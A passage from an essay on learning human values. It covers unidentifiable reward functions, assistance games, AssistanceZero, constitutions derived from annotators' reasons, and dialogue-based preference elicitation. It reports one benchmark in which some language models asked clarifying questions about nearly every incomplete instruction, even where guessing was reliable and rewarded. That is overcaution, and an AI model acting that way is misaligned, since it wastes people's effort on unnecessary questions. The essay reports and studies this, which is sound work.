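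Suppose an experimenter runs Amin and Singh's gambles on Ana twice. On Tuesday, by email, she rates a sober evening close to the best evening possible. On Saturday, with the tray in front of her, she rates it close to the worst. Each set of choices is internally consistent, and the procedure turns each into an exact reward function, but no further experiment would show which one is hers.

An experiment puts Ana in a situation and records what she does there. All possible experiments together could therefore give the learner at most her policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that even the whole policy isn't enough to determine her values. The mirror-image Ana, who wants the opposite of everything the ordinary Ana wants, takes the same route through every maze. Choosing tests well only helps the learner find the policy sooner.

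An experiment can't show on its own that someone is irrational. If Ana picks whichever drink is on the left, we can rule out a rational planner with a reward function that depends only on the drink, but not a rational planner with a reward function on which she cares a great deal about left and right. Most of us would dismiss the second explanation at once, but we would be relying on a view about what people can sensibly want, which we didn't get from the experiment.

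Once the learner has such a view, experiments become powerful again. If it assumes that Ana discounts the future hyperbolically, as Evans and colleagues' program did, it can vary the delay between her choice and the drink and measure how strong the effect is. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* found that a passive observer who assumes only that a person does well in the long run can learn that person's favourite option and little else. An experimenter could remove the favourite, see what the person settles on next, and repeat the process to rank the other options. The experimenter would still have to assume that people eventually settle on what they like.

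A learner that can't run any more tests has to act despite the remaining ambiguity. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, suggest choosing the action with the least bad worst outcome across all the reward functions that still fit the evidence. This is sensible when only a few candidates are left, but if every reward function still fits, even that action's worst outcome can be terrible.

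### Asking her

Asking Ana which set of choices she stands by doesn't settle the question, because her answers are part of her policy too, including her answer to "do you really mean it?". So the theorem applies even to a complete transcript of her replies to every question anyone could ask. The mirror-image Ana longs to drink, but she is as bad at saying what she wants as she is at getting it, so she answers yes when asked whether she values sobriety and whether she is being honest.

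Ana's answer is about her values, unlike her walk to the bar, but a learner can use what the answer is about only if it assumes some connection between what people say and what they want. Lazzati and Metelli list the kinds of evidence researchers use to learn rewards, and each comes with such a connection. For example, "I prefer the second" becomes the constraint that the second option has at least as much total reward as the first. Without such a connection, the learner knows only that Ana tends to make certain sounds when her friends make certain others.

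The philosopher W. V. Quine described a similar predicament in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist is trying to translate a language no outsider has learned. A white rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The word could mean "rabbit", "white" or "animal". Quine points out that just listening won't settle which, because nobody says everything that is true of what they see. The linguist has to test the possible meanings himself, as an experimenter would. He can ask "Gavagai?" when a brown rabbit appears, and if the speaker agrees, the word doesn't mean "white". He can ask again when a dog appears, and if the speaker disagrees, it doesn't mean "animal".

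However, Quine's linguist has to know which reply means yes. He can't rely on gestures, since a nod can mean no. He guesses, then checks by repeating people's own statements back to them and seeing which reply he usually gets. This works if people mostly agree with what they have just said, which is a modest assumption about their rationality. If he confused yes with no, he would translate statements as their negations.

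Even then, no set of questions can narrow the possible translations to one. Whenever a rabbit is in view, an undetached part of a rabbit is too, so speakers will agree to "Gavagai?" on the same occasions whichever it means. The linguist could point to an ear and then a foot and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. But he would have to ask in their language, and the word he takes for "the same as" might mean "part of the same animal as". If he makes enough adjustments to his translations of other words, both translations of "gavagai" fit every answer.

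Gareth Evans, another philosopher, objected in 1975 that combinations of words narrow down the possible translations. If "gavagai" meant a rabbit part, people should agree to "white gavagai" on seeing a brown rabbit with one white foot. Someone determined to save the translation can reinterpret "white" as well, but the translation becomes more and more contrived. That is a fair reason to prefer "rabbit", but it doesn't help much with Ana, because her mirror image takes only a couple of minus signs. A mistake about Ana also has worse practical consequences. A linguist who takes "gavagai" to mean a rabbit part can still hunt successfully with the speakers, but a machine that gets Ana's preferences backwards will keep refilling her glass.

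To learn from Ana's answer, then, the learner needs some reason to treat it as sincere, meaning that she says what she thinks, and as authoritative, meaning that what she thinks counts towards what she values. It can partly check her sincerity by asking about things it can verify, such as how she got to the wedding. It can reasonably extend that trust to what she says about her values, though this goes beyond what it has checked. Authority is harder to establish because people's considered views change. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people what it was rational to choose in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and then argued for one of the answers. Some people changed their minds. A learner that defers to these people has to decide whether to count the answer they gave before the argument or the one they gave after it.

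McGeer holds that such an answer is partly a commitment Ana will try to live up to, which would be one reason to give it authority. An engineer could build into a machine the assumption that her answers have authority, and Ana's friends make that assumption without noticing. Neither the machine nor her friends could establish it by asking her another question, because they would need the same assumption to believe her reply.

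## What changes when people know the learner is trying to understand them?

So far the machine at the wedding has watched Ana or arranged trays for her to react to, while she got on with her evening. Suppose she now finds out that it is trying to learn what she wants so that it can help her. When the waiter heads her way, she turns her glass upside down and looks at the machine. She could have said no to the waiter, but an upturned glass also shows someone across the room that she doesn't want a drink. She is now acting partly to inform the machine, which makes it an addressee.

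A learner that treats everything she does as an attempt to get what she wants might wrongly conclude that she likes her glassware upside down.

### A game in which one player knows the goal

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described this situation as a game for a person and a robot. Researchers now usually call it an *assistance game*. Only the person knows the reward function. The robot starts with a probability for each reward function the person might have, and the person knows those probabilities. Both players act, see each other's actions, and score points according to the person's reward function, which stays the same throughout the game.

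Scoring a robot by a person's reward function is different from having the robot adopt that function as its own. If a robot infers from watching people in the morning that they want coffee, it should try to get them coffee rather than start wanting coffee itself.

The person has an incentive to behave informatively, even though the rules don't require teaching, because a robot that knows the goal earns more points for both players, as *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) points out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which the person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

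Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth only 1. A robot that assumes the person is working alone would infer from the two staples that staples are worth more, probably a good deal more, and would make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot infers that they are equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 by making one of each instead of two staples, but what the robot makes is worth 4.1 more.

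Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to prove that acting as if alone isn't always the best response to a robot that expects you to do so. They also simulated demonstrations on a map, using 500 random reward functions. The robot learned more from a demonstrator who chose a path to inform it than from one who only collected as much reward as possible. It was easiest to teach when it expected moderate noise in the person's choices. If it expected perfect choices, the same path was optimal under too many reward functions, and if it expected random choices, it learned nothing from them.

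In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found a faster way to solve such games and tested it on a cooking task. The person wants either a sandwich or tomato soup but can't say which, and the person and the learner both add ingredients. In the solutions, the person sometimes makes moves that would be poor for a cook working alone, because those moves better signal which dish the person wants.

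All these solutions specify what both players should do, but nobody can program the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open how two independent players would find matching strategies. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives methods for the players to learn their strategies over many rounds. In the long run, the pair gets at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the reward from the best joint strategy. The paper also proves that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable.

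### Showing and doing

People act differently when they want someone to learn from them. In *Showing versus Doing* (2026, first published in 2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues had 60 people cross a grid of coloured tiles to reach a goal. Each of three colours was either safe or lost the player 2 points, and the participants knew which. Some simply played for points. The others, the demonstrators, knew that another person would watch their route and then play on a different grid, and that they would earn that person's points as well as their own.

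The players took efficient routes. The demonstrators wandered over all the safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and went back and forth between safe colours. On average, they returned to a tile they had already visited 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for the players. Both groups won about the same number of points. In a simpler task, where reaching the goal already revealed its location, people still tended to choose the less ambiguous route if they were showing it to someone.

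Ho and colleagues then gave the routes to a standard program for inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that nobody is trying to teach it. It still worked out the value of the colours better from the demonstrators' routes than from the players'. So a learner can benefit from being taught even if it isn't designed to recognise teaching.

### Two block shapes

A learner that does know can sometimes do much better. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example small enough to work through completely. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes out of four blocks, two of which are already stacked. The person adds the third block and then the robot adds the fourth. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The pair earns a point for each block in a correct place and loses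 a point for each mistake.

| Person's block | Robot's block | Points if the person wants the wide shape | Points if the person wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | Side | 2 | 0 |
| Side | Top | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Side | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Top | −2 | 0 |

Someone who wants the wide shape has to put the block at the side, but someone who wants the tall shape can start with either block and, working alone, has no reason to prefer one.

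Suppose the person puts the block at the side, and let b be the probability that the robot gave the wide shape beforehand. If the robot models the person as working alone and never making a mistake, it expects this move every time from someone who wants the wide shape, and half the time from someone who wants the tall one. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of the wide shape is

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b/(1 + b)

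With b = 0.2, this is one third, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person starts on top instead, the robot becomes certain that the goal is the tall shape and completes it by putting its own block at the side. Either way, a person who wants the wide shape cannot get it.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call 2b/(1 + b) an *inference ceiling*. The formula already assumes a perfectly rational person, so a more rational one couldn't raise the ceiling. When b is below one third, the ceiling is below one half, so the robot builds the tall shape whatever the person does. Similar ceilings appear in larger games whenever the best move for one goal is also a best move for another.

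To get past the ceiling, the robot has to model the person as someone who considers how the robot will react. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac do this with four levels of reasoning:

- H0 is a person who builds as if alone.
- R1 is a robot that assumes the person is H0. This is the robot that runs into the ceiling.
- H2 is a person who expects to be working with R1 and chooses the move that will get the best result from it.
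- R3 is a robot that assumes the person is H2.

H2 can influence R1, even though R1 builds the tall shape either way, because H2 expects R1 to follow the noisy formula and so to make occasional mistakes. After a first block on top, R1 is sure of the tall shape and will rarely get the last block wrong. After a first block at the side, it is only two thirds sure and will make more mistakes. With b = 0.2 and the robot's reliability α set to 1, someone who wants the tall shape can expect R1 to spoil it 12 percent of the time after starting on top and 34 percent after starting at the side.

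That breaks the tie, because each kind of person now has a different best first move. Someone who wants the tall shape expects 1.76 points from starting on top and 1.32 from starting at the side. Someone who wants the wide shape expects 0.68 points from starting at the side and −0.24 from starting on top. So when R3 sees a block at the side, it infers that the person wants the wide shape. The more reliable the person is, the closer R3 gets to certainty, even if the wide shape seemed very unlikely at first.

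The result depends heavily on the limit. If H2 thinks that R1 hardly ever makes mistakes, the choice barely matters to someone who wants the tall shape. With α = 10, the difference shrinks to about 0.0025 points, and a real person would have to be extraordinarily sensitive to act on it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also offer a less demanding interpretation, comparing the code, in which the side means wide and the top means tall, to choosing noon as a default time to meet. People choose noon because it stands out and they expect others to choose it too.

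The proof that R3 and H2 are the best possible pair requires several conditions. Each goal must have a best signal that is not also a best signal for another goal. The pair must be able to signal and still score as much as if the robot had known the goal all along. Both players must be perfectly reliable in the limit, and both must know the robot's starting probabilities. The office supplies example fails the second condition, because the person there gives up 0.02 points to send the signal.

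### When the person isn't signalling

R3's certainty depends on its assumption about the person. Someone who wants the tall shape and has never thought about codes will start at the side half the time, and R3 will then confidently build the wrong shape. If one person in five wants the wide shape, and the robot has been given that figure, the average scores are as follows.

| Robot | Person builds as if alone | Person signals |
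|---|---|---|
| R1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| R3 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

R3 does better only if more than half of the people it works with are signalling. If only one person in a hundred wants the wide shape, the required share rises to about 98 percent.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that the scores follow this order in any game where the two players share a payoff. They call people *literal* if they simply pursue the goal and *pedagogic* if they try to teach it, and they label robots by the kind of person the robot expects. From best to worst, allowing for ties, the pairs are:

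1. a pedagogic person with a pedagogic robot,
2. a pedagogic person with a literal robot,
3. a literal person with a literal robot,
4. a literal person with a pedagogic robot.

A pedagogic robot is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic person, so that pair ranks first. Teaching a literal robot is by definition at least as good as ignoring it, so a pedagogic person with a literal robot ranks second, and a literal person with a literal robot ranks third. A literal robot is the best partner for a literal person, so a literal person with a pedagogic robot ranks last. It is therefore safer to assume that someone is not teaching if you aren't sure.

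Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on the data from Ho and colleagues' coloured tiles. As expected, the pedagogic robot did worse with people who were just playing than the literal robot did with people who were trying to teach. But even with people who were trying to teach, the pedagogic robot did slightly worse than the literal one, though that gap could be due to chance. One reason is that people teach in different ways, or forget to. The pedagogic model described only 70 percent of the would-be teachers better than the literal model did. But when Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pedagogic robot was still right 90 percent of the time and did better than the literal one. The real people must also have departed from the model in other, unknown ways.

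Having the robot allow for a mixture of teaching and plain playing made no difference. Milli and Dragan also show that a model can get better at predicting what people do and worse at inferring what they want. In their example, recast as a wedding, three guests want to go home and six want to stay. Of the three, two check their watches and one yawns. Of the six, two yawn and four dance. In an accurate model, a third of each group yawns, so a robot that starts by treating the two wishes as equally likely learns nothing from a yawn. In a less accurate model, two thirds of those who want to stay yawn. With this model, the robot infers that a yawning guest probably wants to stay, which is true of two of the three yawners. The less accurate model helps because its error happens to make up for the robot's mistaken assumption that the groups are the same size. The example proves that this can happen,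 but not that it is common.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a robot like R3 responds more to what people do, even if its model of them is wrong. Anyone who knows the code can get either shape from R3, whatever its prior beliefs, but nobody can get the wide shape from R1 when b is below one third. They call R3 *corrigible* for this reason. This is a good argument about control, which matters most when someone wants the rare thing. It doesn't answer Milli and Dragan when people don't know the code, although someone who has watched the wrong shape go up once or twice may learn it quickly.

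A better learner would work out which kind of person it is dealing with. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi et al., 2026) tested whether language models do this. The models built block structures from the instructions of two speakers, who each sometimes left out a colour or a number. When Pia left something out, the obvious guess, such as using the same colour as before, was always right, but when Lisa did, it was wrong two times out of three. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and asking a question lost 5, so it made sense to guess with Pia and ask Lisa.

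None of the three models, all from 2025, did this. Each speaker gave 12 incomplete instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked about an average of 11.75 of Pia's and about 12 of Lisa's, Claude Opus 4.5 asked about 8.5 and 9.5, and GPT-5.1 asked about almost none. Yet when Bila and colleagues had the models rate their confidence instead of asking questions, all three gave lower ratings for Lisa's incomplete instructions than for Pia's, though Claude's were only slightly lower. People in a similar experiment did question Lisa more often than Pia, even though nobody answered them, but only half of them asked anything.

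People may also signal things that aren't true. The two players in an assistance game want the same outcome, but an applicant and an employer may not. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, found that people present themselves as more analytical when an AI is assessing them, because they think AI values this. The machine can learn much less from Ana's upturned glass if she suspects that it reports to her sister.

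### Building a house together

Most assistance games have had fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) scales them up to more than 10^400 possible goals in Minecraft, a computer game in which players build with blocks. The person can see the plan of a house on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid. The assistant can see the person's actions and the blocks laid so far, but not the plan.

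A standard reinforcement learning method produced an assistant that did almost nothing. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong and lost points, so it stopped placing blocks. AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It uses a neural network to predict the plan and the person's next actions, then uses these predictions to search ahead for useful moves.

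Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with two assistants based on common ways of training AI. One learned to predict what a builder would do next, much as code completion tools do. The other learned this too, then learned to imitate a human assistant, as chatbots do in an early stage of their training. A simulated person needed about 245 actions to build a house alone. The two comparison assistants each saved four or five actions, while AssistanceZero saved about 65 and built roughly a quarter of the house itself.

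Sixteen people then built a house five times each. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in random order. They rated the imitating assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. The way AssistanceZero learned from corrections impressed participants. In one case it built the walls too high, and after the person broke off one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

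The imitating assistant was a fairly weak baseline because it had seen a human assistant at work in only nine sessions. Still, the results are good evidence that a learner helps more when it considers many possible goals and works alongside the person while narrowing them down.

These results are weaker evidence about teaching. In the formal model, the simulated person's actions depend on the plan and the blocks, but not on what the assistant believes. The simulated people used in training could also take earlier moves into account. Half the recordings they were based on showed people who had a human assistant, so the simulated people may have picked up some habits of signalling. It clearly mattered how lifelike they were. Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight versions, and those that pursued the goal rationally, with or without noise, produced the worst assistants. The best versions combined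 imitation of real players with some planning.

### A convention both sides make true

Behaviour alone can't supply a normative assumption, but a convention can supply part of one. A block at the side comes to mean the wide shape when the person chooses moves expecting the robot to read them this way, and the robot reads them this way expecting the person to choose them so. Without the convention, the move wouldn't establish that the person wants the wide shape, since half of those who want the tall shape would make it too. The philosopher David Lewis explained conventions, including those of language, similarly in *Convention* (1969).

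An engineer who builds a normative assumption into a learner is guessing about people, but two parties to a convention can make their assumption right by sticking to it. For example, an upturned glass means "no more for me" between Ana and the machine if they both treat it that way.

The theorem still holds, since the mirror-image Ana turns her glass over too. To rule out the mirror image, the machine has to assume that Ana is trying to be understood and is reasonably good at it. But if that assumption is right, the machine has a reason to treat her signals as sincere, since in an assistance game she would only lose by misleading it.

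The convention gives the machine no reason to treat Ana's requests as authoritative. In an assistance game, the person knows the goal by definition. But Ana wrote on Tuesday that she wanted a sober evening, and on Saturday she is holding out her glass. The machine can correctly read the gesture as a request for wine and still not know whether to follow it or her note.

### Could somebody else read the signals?

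Suppose a second machine watches Ana and the first machine from across the room and knows how they signal to each other. In the block example, this onlooker would do as well as the robot, because the code doesn't depend on what the robot believed at the start. Anyone who knows that the side means wide can read the move. An onlooker who didn't know the code could probably learn it by seeing which shapes pleased people.

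In most assistance games, though, the best signal depends on what the learner already believes. For example, a demonstrator on the coloured tiles whose learner already knows that purple is safe will spend her time on cyan and skip purple. An onlooker who thinks she is teaching a beginner may well conclude that purple is dangerous.

The onlooker can avoid this mistake by keeping track of what the learner knows. If the learner's starting probabilities are public and every move is visible, the onlooker can work out the learner's beliefs as well as the demonstrator can, so it can interpret her actions as well as the learner can. But if Ana and the first machine have had a month of breakfasts together, her signals may rely on what it learned there, and the second machine would also need a record of those breakfasts.

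None of this requires either machine to be answerable to Ana. R3 never gives a reason or asks for one, and the person can't hold it to anything it has done. To signal, Ana only needs somebody to inform, and others can also use her signals once she has made them. The evidence claim is therefore half right here, because Ana wouldn't have turned her glass over if she had nobody to inform, but the second machine can see the glass too.

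Even with a full record, the second machine has to rely on signals meant for the first. Like the overhearers in the tangram experiments, it gets help only with what others are unsure about. To get help with what it is unsure about itself, it would have to let Ana know that it was trying to understand her too.

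## Does asking for reasons reveal what choices leave open?

An upturned glass shows that Ana doesn't want a drink, but not why. She may be keeping her resolution, or driving home, or she may dislike the house white. The reason affects what a machine should do for her at the next wedding, and a machine that can talk can ask her what it is.

Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, give an example of how much a choice can leave open. Someone types "I have a flurk in my glooben!" to a chatbot. In one reply, the chatbot says it doesn't speak "whatever language that is" and asks for the problem in English. In a second, longer reply, it says it doesn't understand "flurk" and "glooben" and asks for more context. An annotator comparing the replies preferred the second. Anyone who saw only this choice might conclude that the annotator likes detail. But the annotator's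 written reason was that, although both replies were polite, the first was "a little snarky" and asking for English seemed dismissive.

More choices could separate these explanations. If the annotator also had to choose between a long, haughty reply and a short, friendly one, a taste for detail would favour the long reply, while a dislike of dismissiveness would favour the short one. But someone has to think of dismissiveness before they can design that test, and the annotator might have objected to many other things. The written reason immediately suggests a good candidate.

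### From reasons to principles

Bell and colleagues use such reasons to write a *constitution*, a list of principles in ordinary language that developers can train a chatbot to follow. In an earlier method, Inverse Constitutional AI, a language model guesses which principles would explain people's choices. The new method starts from what people wrote:

1. A language model rewrites each reason as a general principle, or as several if the reason makes several points.
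2. A program groups the principles that are close in meaning.
3. A language model summarises the five most typical principles in each group.
4. For each summary, a language model works out which reply in each original pair follows it better, or sets the pair aside if the principle is irrelevant. The method keeps the summaries that best match people's choices.

In the last step, a principle's score is its number of matches divided by the sum of nine and the number of relevant pairs. A principle that applies to only one pair and matches it scores 0.1, while one that matches 80 of 91 relevant pairs scores 0.8. So a rule against dismissiveness would score badly if it didn't fit what people chose elsewhere, however many of them had written it down.

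Only five of the ten principles in the final constitution come from these reasons. People comparing two replies rarely mention something that both get right, so someone reading their reasons might never learn that they care about it. Bell and colleagues therefore took the other five principles from PRISM, a survey in which people had described in general terms how AI should behave. Words related to fairness appeared in 11.5 percent of the PRISM answers but in only 0.7 percent of the annotators' reasons.

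Bell and colleagues then showed 51 people this constitution next to one made by the earlier method. For their own use, 41 people preferred the new one and 10 preferred the old one. The result was almost the same when they were asked which should govern AI for the whole United States. Forty-three thought the new one had the better moral grounding, and two thought the old one did.

The new constitution could draw on the PRISM answers as well as the reasons, and those general statements may explain most of its success. All 70 comments that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured it, and those themes are much more common in PRISM than in the reasons. A third constitution, made from the reasons alone, would have shown how much the reasons contributed.

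Another 50 people rated principles from both constitutions one at a time, without seeing the full lists. They rated the two sets about the same, except on fairness, where they rated the old principles slightly higher. Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. That seems right, since hardly anyone objects to "Provide helpful, relevant information to the user", and you only notice that a list has nothing about ethics when you see the whole list.

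The team also trained a small language model on each constitution. The two models scored almost the same on tests of general knowledge (62.4 and 62.1 percent) and social bias (42.3 and 42.7 percent). But on 100 prompts designed to provoke bad answers, the model trained on the new constitution made harmful or violent suggestions in 11 percent of its answers, compared with 37 percent for the other. The researchers classified these answers themselves, and the PRISM principles could explain this difference too.

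An onlooker could have done everything Bell and colleagues did. Other researchers had already collected the reasons as part of a different project, and the annotators never communicated with the system that learned from them. The study examines how useful written reasons are to anyone who can read them, and it leaves open whether a learner gains anything by talking to people itself.

### A learner that guesses aloud

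Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, compared conversation with explanation alone. Their system asks a person to judge short episodes by a value, such as respectfulness, and runs in two loops.

The first loop is meant to help people work out what they think. A program groups the episodes and picks a typical one from each group. The person says whether each of these is respectful, and why. A language model then tries to infer the person's criteria, suggests other things they might consider, and prompts them to respond. If the person's idea of respect has changed, they judge the episodes again.

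In the second loop, the model looks for the episode it is least sure about. It gives each new episode a probability p of being respectful and q of being disrespectful, and calculates its uncertainty as

U = 1 − |p − q|

U is 1 when p and q are both 0.5, and 0.1 when they are 0.95 and 0.05. The person judges and explains the episode with the highest U, and the model repeats the search until no episode leaves it very uncertain. To save time, each loop ran at most once in the studies.

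In the first study, 21 people at the University of Waterloo watched a blue figure gather apples on a grid. The grid had some rubbish on it and four orchards, each belonging to a different figure. People's ideas of respect varied a lot. One participant considered only whether the figures kept to their own orchards, while three others weighed seven considerations each. In the second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident.

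After the conversation, each person labelled 50 cases, and Blair and colleagues tested the system on 20 of them. They compared it with a version that chose its examples in the same way and had people's explanations, but didn't offer guesses or ask for a response to them. They also trained ordinary neural networks on up to 30 labels from each person, without explanations. (In both studies, random guessing would score about 50 percent.)

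| Learner | Respectful figure | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations and dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Explanations only | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on one person's 30 labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

Dialogue added 9 points in the first study and 12 in the second. The first gain is fairly reliable, with a margin of 4 points either way. The second comes from only nine people and could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 27 points.

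The networks did best where people agreed. In the car study, where agreement was higher, 30 plain labels worked better than a conversation about six examples. In the orchard study, a network trained on everyone's labels did no better than guessing, and a conversation about four examples worked better than 30 labels from the same person. A learner should therefore talk to people when they disagree and don't have the patience to label many examples.

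It is harder to tell why the dialogue helped. The learner with dialogue had more text to work from, and a printed list of things to consider might have prompted people to write just as much. The timing also favoured the dialogue, because people labelled the test cases after the conversation. If the conversation had changed what they meant by respect, the learner without dialogue had to predict the new meaning from explanations of the old one. Several people said in interviews that the system's suggestions had made them reconsider. But Blair and colleagues report that only 7 of the 21 people in the first study, and 1 of the 9 in the second, entered the loop for revising their ideas. For most people, the benefit probably came from spelling out a view they already held.

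For Ana, the first loop might go like this. The machine says, "You seem to turn down drinks when your sister is around. Is it about her?" Ana says she turns them down at weddings, because she has never managed small talk without a glass in her hand and wants to learn. Her sister happens to come to all of them. Ana might not have thought to mention this if the machine hadn't guessed wrong.

An onlooker can also read this conversation. In Blair and colleagues' system, the final judge is a language model that reads the whole transcript, and a second model given the same transcript could do the same job. But the onlooker can't choose the next question, which the system does in its second loop.

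### Five minutes of questions

In an earlier study, *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 interview people about their preferences, an approach they called *generative active task elicitation*, or GATE. Each five-minute interview was about which articles the person would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what counts as a valid email address. Depending on the group, GPT-4 made up cases for people to judge, asked yes-or-no questions, or asked open questions. Each person then judged some new cases, and GPT-4 used the transcript to estimate how likely the person was to say yes to each.

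Li and colleagues mainly compared questioning people with having them write a paragraph about their preferences. The study had 388 participants, with 20 to 30 in each group. Questioning beat the paragraph in 6 of 10 comparisons of how well GPT-4 predicted people's answers, and in 7 of 10 when they also counted how quickly the predictions improved. Yes-or-no questions beat the paragraph on all three topics. People found most kinds of questioning no more tiring than writing, and often less.

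The loaf of bread is the topic most relevant to value learning, but the advantage of questioning there could be due to chance. The email addresses are more instructive. GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with people's paragraphs about them than with no information at all. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk", and later accepted one ending in ".edu". The written rule was narrower than the standard this person applied, and a single question about universities could have shown that. Likewise, "I don't drink" is a poor guide to whether someone will eat sherry trifle, but asking them about trifle could settle it.

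Having a language model ask questions is now common enough that *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) uses it as a baseline. The model asks a person a single question at a time, often with a scale from 1 to 5, and then writes a profile of the person's preferences, leaving out any the person has given no evidence of. A second assistant, which has never spoken to the person, receives the profile and does the task. It is therefore an onlooker that benefits from the first model's questions.

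Whether a statement of preference helps depends on the learner's ability to use it. In *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (2025), language models had to pick the best option for someone, such as a flight or a pair of headphones, with and without a sentence or two about what the person wanted. With one of two selection methods, a Llama model did better with the statement on all four sets of options. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model built for efficiency, the statement mostly made no clear difference.

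Some researchers have tried to identify values without asking people for their reasons. In *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations*, Motnikar, Baum and colleagues (2025) studied 187 ethically sensitive conversations from the logs of 16,908 sessions with a career-advice chatbot run by a European employment service. They identified nine values at stake, such as truthfulness, and 32 ways the chatbot had failed to respect them. This is a good way to find a chatbot's faults, but the researchers had to judge for themselves what had gone wrong in each conversation. They could not tell from the logs whether a jobseeker who logged off had been hurt or had left for an unrelated reason.

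### Behind the slogans

People asked about their values often answer with a slogan. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried to get more than slogans by asking what people pay attention to when they make a choice. They count something as a value only if the person sees attending to it as part of living well, and not just as a means to something else. For example, when you choose a restaurant for dinner with a dear friend, wanting a place where the two of you can be close is one of your values, while checking that it's open is only a means to having dinner.

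The participants were 500 Americans, chosen to match the country in age, sex and politics. Each picked one of three difficult questions that a user might ask a chatbot, such as what a Christian girl who is considering an abortion should do. GPT-4 then interviewed them about what the chatbot should consider in its answer. If somebody said "Abortion is murder", GPT-4 could ask what good thing that rule protects, when they had lived by it themselves, or what someone they admired would pay attention to. It then wrote a *values card*, which the participant could edit until satisfied. Ninety-seven percent of participants ended up with a card.

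Klingefjord and colleagues then studied how the values relate to one another. GPT-4 wrote short stories in which a character moves from one card's value to another's, and participants said whether the character had become wiser. If most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting *moral graph* had 85 values and 100 arrows. They ranked the values with PageRank, the method behind Google's early search results, so a value ranks highly if people find it wiser than other values that rank highly.

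The ranking revealed expertise that nobody had looked for in advance. Women who had considered or had an abortion most often described a value the system named "Informed Autonomy". As more people voted, this value rose towards the top of the PageRank list but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. Klingefjord and colleagues also report that 89.1 percent of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89 percent thought their own value was placed fairly in the graph.

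The stories are the weak point because GPT-4 wrote each one to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, and a good storyteller might make the opposite change look just as wise. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They also hadn't yet trained a model on the graph in a way that would show whether people like the result. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) includes the moral graph in a broader programme for aligning institutions as well as AI. The programme uses "thick models of value", meant to capture the criteria behind people's slogans.

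The moral graph also gives people more say than the other systems do, because they can correct the card that describes their values. Bell and colleagues' annotators never saw the principles made from their reasons, and Bell and colleagues say the people affected should discuss and approve a constitution before anyone uses it. Blair and colleagues' participants could tell the system that its guess was wrong. But people can make these corrections only during the interview. If the machine later brings Ana a glass of wine, she can't demand an explanation or hold it to what it seemed to understand in the spring.

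### Feeling understood

Most of the evidence for the moral graph is people saying they felt represented. A recent experiment gives some reason not to rely on such reports. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday tasks, such as choosing a smart lock and arranging to have it fitted within a week. For half of them, an AI assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Everyone then received a plan for each task, and two of the three plans broke a requirement clearly stated in the instructions. For example, one plan had the lock arriving after two weeks.

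People who had answered questions felt that the assistant understood them better. They also spent less time reading each plan, an average of 55 seconds compared with 81 for the others, and accepted more of the faulty plans without changes, 52 percent compared with 39 percent. They were especially likely to miss faults in the matters they had just been asked about, accepting 60 percent of the plans with a fault there and 43 percent of the plans with a fault elsewhere.

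Some of this extra trust was deserved. The assistant used the answers of the people it asked and picked preferences at random for the others, so its plans did suit the first group better. But the faults were equally serious in both groups. Someone who has just had a good conversation with a value learner may therefore be less likely to notice that it has misunderstood. For example, if Ana tells the machine about her resolution, she may not check whether it has ordered the trifle.

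### Reasons invented after the choice

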